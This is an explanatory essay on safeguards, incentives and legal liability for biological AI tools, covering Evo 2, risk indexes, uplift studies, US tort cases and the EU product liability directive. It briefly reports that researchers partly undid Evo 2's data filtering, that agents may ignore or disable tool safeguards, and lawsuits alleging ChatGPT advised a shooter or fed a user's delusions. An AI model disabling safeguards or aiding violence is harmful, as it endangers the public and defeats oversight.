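# Liability, incentives and accountability for AI tools in biology

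## AI tools for biology and the limits of technical safeguards

Biological AI tools are AI models trained mainly on biological data, such as protein structures or genomes, to predict or design biological molecules and systems. Scientists use them to search for drugs, design vaccines and work out what a mutation does. Some of these abilities could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Developers can make that harder with technical safeguards, which are features of a tool, its training data or the servers that host it. But safeguards only work if someone builds them, maintains them and is accountable when they fail, and most developers of these tools report no safeguards. Lawyers, economists and policy researchers have proposed ways to change this, including court-awarded damages, insurance, legal duties, conditions on research grants, checks on users and suppliers, and rewards.

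### What the tools do

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Structure largely determines function, so the prediction helps researchers see what a protein does and which molecules might bind to it. RFdiffusion generates new protein structures to meet a user's requirement, such as binding to a particular target. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life. Evo 2 can generate sequences on the scale of a million base pairs. Researchers have used it and its predecessor to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting phages were viable in the laboratory. Nobody has published a comparable result for a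 new human pathogen, which would also need traits such as efficient spread between people.

General-purpose models, usually large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are used for many tasks, including biology. They take in and return language, and can explain a method, plan an experiment, write code or suggest why a procedure failed. The inputs and outputs of biological AI tools are sequences and structures, so the user normally has to know how to prepare the input and interpret the output.

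*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a February 2026 survey by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, while well-resourced companies dominate frontier language models. The largest training runs for biology-specific models use about a hundredth of the computing power of the largest language-model runs. Zakaria (2026) argues in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that many of these tools need only modest computing power and open datasets, so export restrictions on hardware may never affect them.

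Agents combine the two kinds of model. An agent is a general-purpose model that can plan, retain memory and operate other software, including biological AI tools. One such system, CRISPR-GPT, planned gene-editing experiments that junior researchers then carried out successfully. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes two effects. An agent can lower the barrier to entry by selecting the tool, preparing the input and interpreting the output for someone who could not do so themselves. It can also increase the maximum possible harm by letting an expert combine several tools in ways that would be hard to manage by hand. The first effect requires only that existing tools become easier to use, not any advance in biology.

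### The main safeguards and their gaps

A developer's first chance to intervene is in choosing the training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans, and the model then performed poorly on predictions about those viruses. This limits vaccine researchers as well as would-be attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum noted in a July 2025 taxonomy of safeguards that worrying abilities can also emerge from combinations of harmless-looking data. The larger problem arises after release. Evo 2 has open weights, so anyone can run and alter the model using its published parameters, and the developers cannot recall it. Independent researchers later restored part of the missing ability. Chan and colleagues reported that the altered model was modestly able to identify variants of SARS-CoV-2 that evade immunity. That falls well short of designing a pathogen, but it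 shows that others could partly undo the filtering.

While a tool is in use, screening software inspects what users ask for and what the model returns, then blocks or flags anything that looks dangerous. Developers of general-purpose models also train them to refuse dangerous requests. Screening works poorly for biological tools, because a request to a protein design tool contains no stated purpose and a dangerous protein need not resemble any known one. Strict filters block legitimate scientists, and loosening them lets more dangerous material through. The filter also normally runs on the host's servers, so anyone who downloads the model's weights and runs them on their own computer avoids it.

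Managed access limits who can use a tool or dataset, based on its risk and on each user's verified identity and purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AlphaProteo, a protein design model that Google DeepMind offers only to select researchers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out a general scheme. Managed access does little against an insider or someone with stolen credentials, and it loses much of its value if a comparable tool is freely available elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum warns that general-purpose models may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools from public material, which would weaken this safeguard even where the host runs it well.

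A fourth idea is to attach a record to each design. Carter and Wheeler, in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, propose that a design tool record how a user arrived at a sequence and sign that record cryptographically, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. A company that makes synthetic DNA could then read the record when it receives an order and use it to assess the customer's intentions. This does not stop anyone from designing a harmful sequence. It helps only if suppliers look for the record, and a missing record means little while most tools produce none. Someone who controls an open-weights copy of a tool can also remove the signing step.

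Three of these safeguards depend on a host who controls access to the model, and releasing the weights removes that control. Data filtering still has an effect after release, but others can undo it. Epoch AI notes that researchers are working on more robust safeguards for open models, though these may have technical limits. Agents add a further difficulty, even for closed tools. Citing recent experiments, the Frontier Model Forum concludes that safeguards inside individual biological tools are unlikely to suffice alone, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

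### How common safeguards are

Two projects have tried to count AI tools for biology. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in September 2025. Its assessors searched for tools in eight categories, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments. According to Zakaria's slides, they found 1,131: 890 from a literature search, 196 from experts and 45 from targeted searches. (Chan and colleagues put the total at 1,107.) The assessors shortlisted 367 tools with potential frontier capabilities and chose 57 of those for close study, scoring each on how much its abilities could aid misuse and on its maturity and availability.

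Thirteen of the 57 tools received a "Red" rating, which RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes as high concern, and 15 received an "Amber" rating, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. The 57 were a hand-picked group of leading tools, so the widely repeated figure of 23% at high concern does not show what share of all biological AI tools is dangerous.

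The index also found that eight of the thirteen Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, but availability feeds into the score, so open tools are more likely to be rated Red in the first place. A more telling result, cited by Chan and colleagues, is that the index found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. If developers were holding back their riskier tools, those tools would be less accessible than the others.

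*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes Epoch AI's first survey, which covered more than 360 models and found safeguards on fewer than 3% of them. Epoch AI's February 2026 survey covered 1,196 models. Staff gathered about 34,000 candidate papers, then used language models to pick out those that described a relevant model released since September 2024 and to extract the details. They reviewed 72 notable models by hand and checked every entry that listed a safeguard.

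| What Epoch AI found | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Any documented safeguard, all 1,196 models | 3.2% |
| Any documented safeguard, frontier language models | 95% |
| Any documented safeguard, all other models | 1.4% |
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | 2.3% |
| Open weights | 23% |
| Access only through a controlled interface | 3.8% |

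Frontier language models, a couple of dozen systems from a handful of companies, account for more than half of the safeguards in the database. The rest come from about seventeen biology-specific models, in a field of nearly 1,200. Around two thirds of those seventeen use safety techniques applied after the main training, about a third filter their data, and roughly one screens inputs or outputs.

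These counts come from published papers, so they miss safeguards that developers built but never wrote up, as well as models that drug companies keep in-house. The manual check removes safeguards that the software wrongly recorded but cannot find ones that the software missed. The true share is therefore probably somewhat above 1.4%, though it would take a great many omissions to change the conclusion that few tools have safeguards. Some tools, such as a model that predicts whether a small molecule will dissolve, hardly need a safeguard. The share of high-concern tools that have one would be more useful, but that figure is not public because Epoch AI releases its safeguard data only on request.

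### The dispute over the size of the risk

Whether three per cent is alarming depends on how much these systems help someone who wants to cause harm, which the literature calls uplift. Peppin and colleagues (2025) examined two routes to harm: language models that supply information and plans, and biological AI tools that help create new agents. They judged the research on both to be young, often speculative, and limited in method and transparency, and they read it as showing no immediate risk from the models available at the time. The early experiments fit that reading. OpenAI gave 100 participants tasks in biological threat creation and found that GPT-4 provided at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain over the internet alone. A RAND exercise found no significant difference in viability between attack plans that teams drew up with a language model and those drawn up without one.

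In February 2026, Hong and colleagues went further and ran a laboratory trial. According to Chan and colleagues, it randomised 153 participants to test whether language models from mid-2025 helped novices complete tasks that modelled parts of a workflow for producing a virus. The models did not significantly improve completion, although participants who had them made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. This is the best evidence so far that hands-on skill remains a barrier, but a null result in 153 people cannot exclude a moderate effect, and the models are now more than a year old. The trial also tested novices using general-purpose models, so it offers little guidance on what a trained biologist could do with a specialised design tool.

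Computer-based tests suggest the opposite. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study across eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about laboratory problems, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own fields scored 22.1%. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that they beat every human expert score on its question-and-answer tests, though its tests of agents were less conclusive. SecureBio's critical remaining concern was that the models could help experts with sophisticated planning.

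The main disagreement is over how far written knowledge leads to success in the lab. Those who see a higher risk think tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice, is less of an obstacle than people assume. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models had already raised the danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* takes a middle position that holds up well. It finds no strong evidence in the developers' own tests that language models enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but mostly because the tests reveal so little either way, and it considers precaution largely justified because of that uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The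 experts' informed guess was that the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would rise substantially if models passed certain performance tests.

Nearly all of this concerns language models. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that the specialised tools may pose the greater danger and will probably need their own policies. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that biological foundation models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations and to handle cases unlike their training data. It also reports that experts saw the preceding months as a period of refinement rather than a fundamental shift. Chan and colleagues' review of the published record includes no trial of these tools like the one by Hong and colleagues. Anyone designing a rule for them has to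 act on a risk that could be small but could also grow quickly.

### Who could answer for misuse

If someone used an AI-assisted design to cause an outbreak, the events leading up to it would have involved several people and organisations, each of whom could have intervened at a different point.

The chain of responsibility starts with a data holder, such as a public repository of viral sequences, which decides who may download what. A developer trains a model on the data, may or may not test it, and chooses how to release it. There is often more than one developer. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models in its dataset were adaptations of an earlier model, 58 of them built on a single family of protein models called ESM-2. The host runs the tool on its servers or distributes the weights, and can check identities and keep logs. The user decides what to use the tool for. The user usually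 works in a laboratory, whose managers control equipment, materials and staff, with money from a funder who could have set terms before the research began. Unless the laboratory makes its own DNA, it orders from a supplier. Synthesis screening, in which the supplier checks both the order and the customer before making the material, is the last chance for an outsider to notice a problem.

Dividing responsibility for safeguards among many organisations makes sense. Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026), in *From capability uplift to capability governance*, argue that risk arises from the connections between data, models, agents and laboratories, and that no single layer determines it. A model that is harmless by itself can become dangerous once an agent can operate it and send the result to an automated laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum also holds that no single entity can manage the combined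 risk. A RAND report of August 2026, summarised in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), calls for broad cooperation across industries as well as more controls.

Dividing responsibility along the supply chain also lets each party excuse itself. The developer can say that the supplier should have caught the order, and the supplier can say that the customer came from a respectable university. The host of an open model can accurately say that it never knew who was using the weights. The parties also differ in their capacity for oversight. A large AI company can staff a safety team, but a four-person academic group with high turnover mostly cannot. Luhachack and colleagues concede that oversight may burden some actors more than others.

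### Why developers build too few safeguards

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that causes it, such as the harm from factory smoke. The harm from a misused biological AI tool is an extreme example, since the victims of an epidemic could be anywhere and almost none of them would have any connection with the developer. The developer, however, bears the burden of a safeguard through staff time, weaker performance on some tasks, and the loss of users to rivals with looser checks.

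In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs $200,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of a $10 billion outbreak by one in ten thousand. It prevents an expected $1 million of harm a year, so society gains $800,000 after paying for it. If the developer bears one per cent of the harm, through lawsuits, lost reputation or its own exposure to the disease, its private benefit is only $10,000 a year. Even a careful developer with no ill intent will not build the safeguard if it considers only its own finances.

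The same reasoning applies to how much a developer spends on safeguards, as well as whether it spends anything. Let *s* be the level of safeguarding, *c*(*s*) its cost, *H*(*s*) the expected harm that remains, and *α* the share of that harm the developer bears. The best level for society minimises *c*(*s*) + *H*(*s*), and at that level the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of harm. The developer instead minimises *c*(*s*) + *αH*(*s*). If *α* is one per cent, it stops spending when another dollar would still prevent $100 of harm. If each extra dollar prevents less harm than the one before, a developer with *α* below one spends less than is best for society, and the gap widens as *α* falls.

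An incentive is a reward or cost that changes which actions are in a person's or organisation's interest. It can raise *α*, as a damages award does, or lower *c*, as a grant for safety work does. A legal duty instead sets a minimum *s* and penalises anything lower. Damages require a court that can trace the harm, and a duty requires a regulator who can say what level is adequate. Neither is easy for biological AI tools.

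A fair objection to stronger incentives is that openness also has positive externalities. The 58 models built on ESM-2 exist because its developers gave it away, and those developers captured little of the value. A rule that charged developers for every harm but gave them no credit for benefits to others would lead them to release too little, perhaps holding back tools that would speed up the response to the next natural outbreak. The argument for stronger incentives is therefore much better for the thirteen Red tools than for the field as a whole.

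Financial incentives alone are not enough, because outsiders often cannot tell what a developer has done. Accountability requires an identified party to explain its conduct to another party that can check it and impose consequences. This begins with documentation, but only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's database have documented risk assessments. RAND is developing an online calculator as part of its successor to the Global Risk Index. Developers will enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, and receive a risk rating with pointers to voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result will not serve as a safety certificate. The calculator could help a small academic group that wants to behave well and has no biosecurity expert to ask, but it would not make the group accountable, because the group would answer to nobody for what it enters or what it does with the rating.

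## Who would be liable if a biological AI tool contributed to an outbreak

Suppose a start-up with $100 million in assets trains a protein design tool and publishes the weights for free. A company that runs a public model repository hosts the weights. A technician at a university downloads the tool, uses it to help create a pathogen in the university's laboratory, and deliberately releases the pathogen. Thousands of people die. The technician has too little money to be worth suing, so the victims' families sue the start-up, the repository and the university.

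No court has decided a claim that a biological AI tool contributed to an outbreak. Victims' families would have to rely on tort law, which lets people seek compensation for wrongs other than breach of contract. A defendant is liable for negligence if it caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies even if the defendant took care. Product liability makes commercial suppliers pay for harm from defective products. It requires no proof of fault in Europe, but many American courts judge a product's design by a test that resembles negligence.

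| Step | US negligence | US product liability | US strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | EU product liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty or scope | Defendant owed the victims reasonable care | Defendant supplied a product commercially | Activity is uncommon and dangerous even with care | Defendant supplied a product commercially in the EU |
| Breach or defect | Defendant was careless | Usually, a safer design was feasible | Nothing further | Product was less safe than the public may expect |
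| Causation | Carelessness led to the harm | Defect led to the harm | The activity's special danger led to the harm | Defect led to the harm, which courts sometimes presume |
| The criminal's act | Must have been foreseeable | Must have been foreseeable | May defeat the claim | Does not reduce liability |
| Damages | Injury, death and property, rarely purely financial loss | Much the same | Much the same | Injury, death, private property and data |

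### Duty

American law generally expects people whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury to take reasonable care. Courts are far more reluctant to require a person or company to control someone else, or to warn others about him, unless the two have a special relationship, such as employer and employee. The families' claim against the start-up therefore depends on how they frame it. If they argue that the company failed to stop the technician, they will probably lose, because it did not know he existed. They would do better to argue that the company's own decision to publish the weights was careless.

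The university would be easier to hold liable, because it employed the technician and controlled the room, equipment and materials. Employers are normally liable for an employee's wrongs only if he committed them in the course of his job, and deliberately releasing a pathogen falls well outside it. But the university could still be liable for its own carelessness, for instance if supervisors ignored complaints about him. If it is a state university, immunity rules may limit the award or block the claim.

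The repository has an extra defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US federal law that prevents courts from treating online services as the publishers of content that others provide. Whether model weights count as such content is unsettled. The families would argue that the weights are working software and that the repository acted more like a shop than a publisher.

Negligence law can discourage oversight. A company that runs a tool on its own servers can read requests and keep logs, so a plaintiff can argue that it knew, or should have known, what a user was planning. That argument is harder to make against a company that releases the model's weights, because it can't see what users do with them. Unless courts treat the release itself as negligent, developers have a reason to give up the control that most safeguards depend on.

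### Breach or defect

Judges often decide whether a defendant was careless by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in which leaving out a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the harm. If the precaution would reduce the probability without eliminating it, *P* is the reduction.

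In a hypothetical example, a safeguard costs $2 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. That reduction of 1 in 20,000 prevents an expected $50 million of harm a year, 25 times the safeguard's cost, so leaving it out would plainly be careless.

The families would struggle to prove any of these figures except the cost. The start-up's experts would cite the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which language models did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks. The families' experts would reply that the technician was not a novice and the tool was not a language model. A jury would have to decide a question that biosecurity researchers still disagree about.

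The start-up would also argue that it followed common practice, since so few biological AI tools have documented safeguards. Courts accept common practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof, because a whole industry can be careless. The families would have a stronger case if there had been a specific warning about the tool, such as a Red rating in the Global Risk Index before its release, because the start-up could then hardly call the danger unforeseeable.

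In a product liability claim, the families must first persuade the court that the tool is a product. Many states then expect them to identify a feasible, safer design. The obvious candidate is a model trained on filtered data. The families could argue that the developers of the Evo 2 model proved such filtering was possible. The start-up could reply that filtering made Evo 2 less useful to vaccine researchers and that others partly undid the filtering.

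Three philosophers, D'Alessandro, Lloyd and Sharadin, have proposed a rule that would remove some of these arguments. *Large Language Models and Biorisk* calls for strong product liability, under which developers of biomedical AI tools would be liable for damage from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as ordinary use. Courts could also consider a developer's reasonable efforts to prevent misuse. If those efforts count as a defence, the rule would be close to negligence, except that the developer would have to explain its precautions rather than leave victims to find the gaps in them. The proposal leaves open how to balance the rule against its effects on medical innovation.

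### Causation and the criminal's own act

Even a careless developer pays only for harm that its carelessness caused. The families must show that the outbreak would probably not have happened without the tool, or if the missing safeguard had been in place. Investigators would first have to establish that the pathogen was not natural, then that the technician used this tool and that its output made a difference. He ran the model on his own computer, so neither the start-up nor the repository has any record of how he used it. If a similar tool was freely available, the start-up would argue that he would have used that one instead.

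In a review of synthetic DNA governance, Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty across the whole supply chain. They note that attribution becomes harder when nobody records design decisions, when synthesis passes through several intermediaries, or when the work crosses borders. The signed design record that Carter and Wheeler propose would supply some of the missing evidence, unless the user had removed the signing step.

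The technician's crime raises a separate problem, because a deliberate crime by someone else can break the legal chain between an earlier careless act and the harm. It normally does not if the risk of that crime is what made the earlier act careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the front door's lock broken cannot necessarily escape liability by blaming the burglar. The families would argue that the same applies to the start-up, since biosecurity safeguards exist to stop people like the technician.

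That argument gets stronger the more evidence there is that the start-up foresaw misuse. A written risk assessment is excellent evidence of foresight, so a developer who studies the danger and releases the tool anyway may be in a worse legal position than one who never studied it. This is one reason some people propose legal protection for companies that test their tools and report the results.

### American lawsuits over violence by chatbot users

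The closest American cases involve chatbots. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Vandana Joshi was suing OpenAI over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband and one other person and wounded six. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the gunman on his plan. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

OpenAI's defence closely follows the steps of the hypothetical claim. The company told a federal court in Florida that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Joshi's lawyers have also had to argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield the company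 (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions that she was spying on him. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court in California, and hers sued in state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because it overlapped with the state one. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he refused in April 2026 because the allegations differed enough for both cases to continue. His ruling was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible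 for either death.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The decision was preliminary and about self-harm, and it does not bind the judge in the Florida State University case.

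Even a clear victory against OpenAI might not help the families in the hypothetical claim. A chatbot's user may reveal his intentions in a conversation that the company stores, but a design tool's user states no purpose, and if the tool's weights are open, the developer has no record of its use. However, OpenAI's argument about factual information would be weaker for a tool that had generated a new harmful design, because the design would not be a fact that anyone could look up.

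### The European Union's new product liability law

A new European Union law will soon make some claims easier for victims. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether downloaded or used through the cloud, and AI providers as manufacturers. Anyone who is injured can claim, even if they never used the product. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault.

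The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A start-up that gives away its model weights to attract customers for a paid service is probably acting commercially, because the directive covers free products supplied for a business purpose. A university group that posts a model alongside its paper is probably not acting commercially, and since universities produce most publicly documented biological models, much of the field is likely to fall outside the directive.

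The scope of the exemption is uncertain. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the European Union's rules, describe open-source licences as allowing anyone to run, copy, study, change and share the software. A licence that forbids harmful uses fits that description poorly, so a developer that adds a biosecurity clause may weaken its claim to the exemption. The developer could still argue that it was not supplying the tool commercially.

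Supplying software in exchange for personal data also counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. According to *New German Product Liability Regime* (Kociok, 2026), the German government's draft read this broadly, assuming a commercial activity whenever someone offers software in exchange for personal data. A university that checks users' identities as part of managed access might therefore have to argue that it was not trading access for their data. This problem would not arise if the university let anyone download the tool anonymously.

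If the start-up is covered, the families must still show a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals extend this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse by a machine operator who loses concentration or by children. Terrorism is very different from these examples. The start-up could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Makers of commercial screening software face a greater risk of liability, because courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so.

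The directive helps the families most in proving their case and in dealing with the criminal's part in the outbreak. If they can make a plausible case, a court can order the start-up to disclose relevant documents, and will presume a defect if it refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the families need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the start-up must then disprove it. The start-up remains fully liable if a defect and a third party's act, such as the criminal's, together caused the damage. Neither a warning label nor a disclaimer in the licence protects it from the victims' claims.

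Victims could recover damages for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. They could not recover purely financial losses, such as those of a restaurant that closed during the outbreak, though such losses could make up much of a trillion-dollar disaster. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the new law removes the financial caps that the old one allowed. Victims have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The final deadline is ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

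Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many have been slow. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had adopted legislation by June 2026, although ten other countries had published drafts. Germany published its act on 27 October. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft, although its government expected to meet the deadline. Delay matters because a directive binds governments, and victims generally cannot use it against a private company until it is written into national law.

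Germany's version gives courts broader powers to order disclosure of evidence than the directive does. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will be able to order it from third parties, including suppliers and software providers, as well as from defendants. In the hypothetical case, those third parties could include the company that sold the technician synthetic DNA.

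Biological AI tools that reached the market before the deadline stay under the old law, though Mondaq's article notes that a substantial modification or update could bring them under the new one. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. A company that restored a filtered model's missing abilities and sold the modified model could therefore be liable for it, but a hobbyist who restored those abilities and posted the model for free could not.

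Families suing a university or another non-commercial developer would have to rely on each country's ordinary negligence law. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made such claims easier by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. The withdrawal leaves the widest gap for academic tools, since product liability does not cover most of them.

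The Law Commission, which advises the British government on legal reform, proposed on 8 October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products, as software already does in the EU. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

### When the harm exceeds the defendant's assets

Suppose the families win at every step. The start-up has $100 million and the disaster cost $1 trillion, so it can pay one ten-thousandth of that cost. It is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court could award, so they do little to deter it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that because such a company can lose no more than its assets, it takes too little care and has less reason to buy insurance.

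Under strict liability, the start-up's expected cost is the chance of the disaster multiplied by what it can pay. That is 1/10,000 × $100 million, or $10,000 a year, without the safeguard and $5,000 with it. The safeguard would cost the start-up $2 million and save it only $5,000, even though it prevents an expected $50 million of harm. The start-up bears no more than 0.01% of the harm, however large the award.

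Negligence does slightly better on this point, as Shavell also showed. If a court would clear any developer that had installed the safeguard, installing it removes the whole $10,000 instead of half. The safeguard then pays for itself at a company with at least $20 billion in assets, compared with $40 billion under strict liability. The largest technology companies have that much, but hardly any makers of biological design tools do, and a large company could put a risky release into a small subsidiary with few assets.

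Adding defendants helps only a little, because no plausible group of them could pay $1 trillion. A well-endowed university does have more assets at stake than a start-up, and the EU rules let a victim recover the full amount from any one of several liable suppliers.

### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, has the most developed proposal for making liability work for disasters of this size. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that current American law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

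Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, in order to remove the need to prove negligence. People who do either must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, because these activities are uncommon and create large risks despite reasonable care. Under the same rule for AI developers, the families would not have to argue over which safeguard the start-up should have built, and developers would have a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought of.

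The comparison with dynamite is weaker for biological AI tools as a group, because most of them pose little danger. A court could more easily accept it for the few tools with worrying abilities, such as the thirteen that the Global Risk Index rated Red. But unlike these tools, dynamite can injure people without a criminal's help, so a court might accept the comparison and still decide that the technician's act broke the chain of causation.

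Strict liability alone does not solve the judgment-proof problem. In Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the harm might be even greater. He calls such risks uninsurable. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for these risks before a catastrophe, through punitive damages in smaller cases where they can afford to pay.

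Suppose that each year the start-up's tool has a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to a small outbreak that causes $10 million of damage, as well as its 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to the trillion-dollar disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million a year. To make the start-up face that cost through small outbreaks alone, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages to each one, since a 1 in 100 chance of paying $10 billion has an expected cost of $100 million. If the safeguard halves both chances, it cuts expected punitive damages by $50 million a year, which equals the expected disaster harm it prevents. A developer that could pay such damages would therefore be willing to spend $2 million on the safeguard.

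The start-up still could not pay. The most it can lose in a small outbreak is $100 million, so halving the chance of one saves it $500,000 a year. That is a hundred times the earlier saving but only a quarter of the safeguard's cost. A company would need about $400 million in assets for the safeguard to be worthwhile, down from $40 billion. Punitive damages would therefore influence many more companies, but not the smallest. The framework that Weil presented in February 2026 also includes liability insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) summary.

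### Objections to Weil's proposal

The proposal depends on warning shots, smaller incidents that come before a disaster and can lead to a lawsuit. Weil concedes in an Institute for Law & AI post that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. This is a serious weakness for biology. If the police arrest the technician before he releases anything, nobody has been injured and nobody can sue. If small outbreaks are ten times rarer than in the example, each would need $100 billion in punitive damages.

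Developers might also prevent the small outbreaks that serve as warnings without preventing the disaster. In the example, a measure that stopped every small outbreak but did nothing about the large one would save a solvent developer $100 million a year in expected punitive damages. Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, so a developer would pay more if the precautions that prevent the small harm would also make the disaster less likely, and little if they would not.

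To set punitive damages, a court would need to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, its cost, the chance of smaller incidents, and how each precaution affects both. A tenfold error in the estimated probability of the disaster would cause a tenfold error in the award. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil suggests that safety researchers could lay the groundwork for these estimates. They would have very little to start from for biological AI tools, because so few developers have documented any tests for dangerous abilities.

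American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003, the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and the award in the example is a thousand times the compensation. Weil's scheme would have a better chance if a statute authorised such awards than if a judge acted alone, but it would still be far from certain to survive. The EU directive provides only for compensation, so a European version would need separate legislation.

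Scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them.

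Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four criteria for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and the available precautions, and it costs less to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

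For small developers of high-concern biological tools, the case for regulation seems much stronger. The start-up could pay for almost none of the damage, and the families might never trace the disaster to the tool. The developer knows its model better than a regulator would, but that advantage is small if it has never tested the model for dangerous abilities. Weil's argument is stronger for large AI companies, which have more money, more safety staff, and logs of what their users do. Shavell expected that the best answer for many risks would combine liability and regulation, and Weil's proposal does not rule that out.

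### Liability for commercial distributors of open weights

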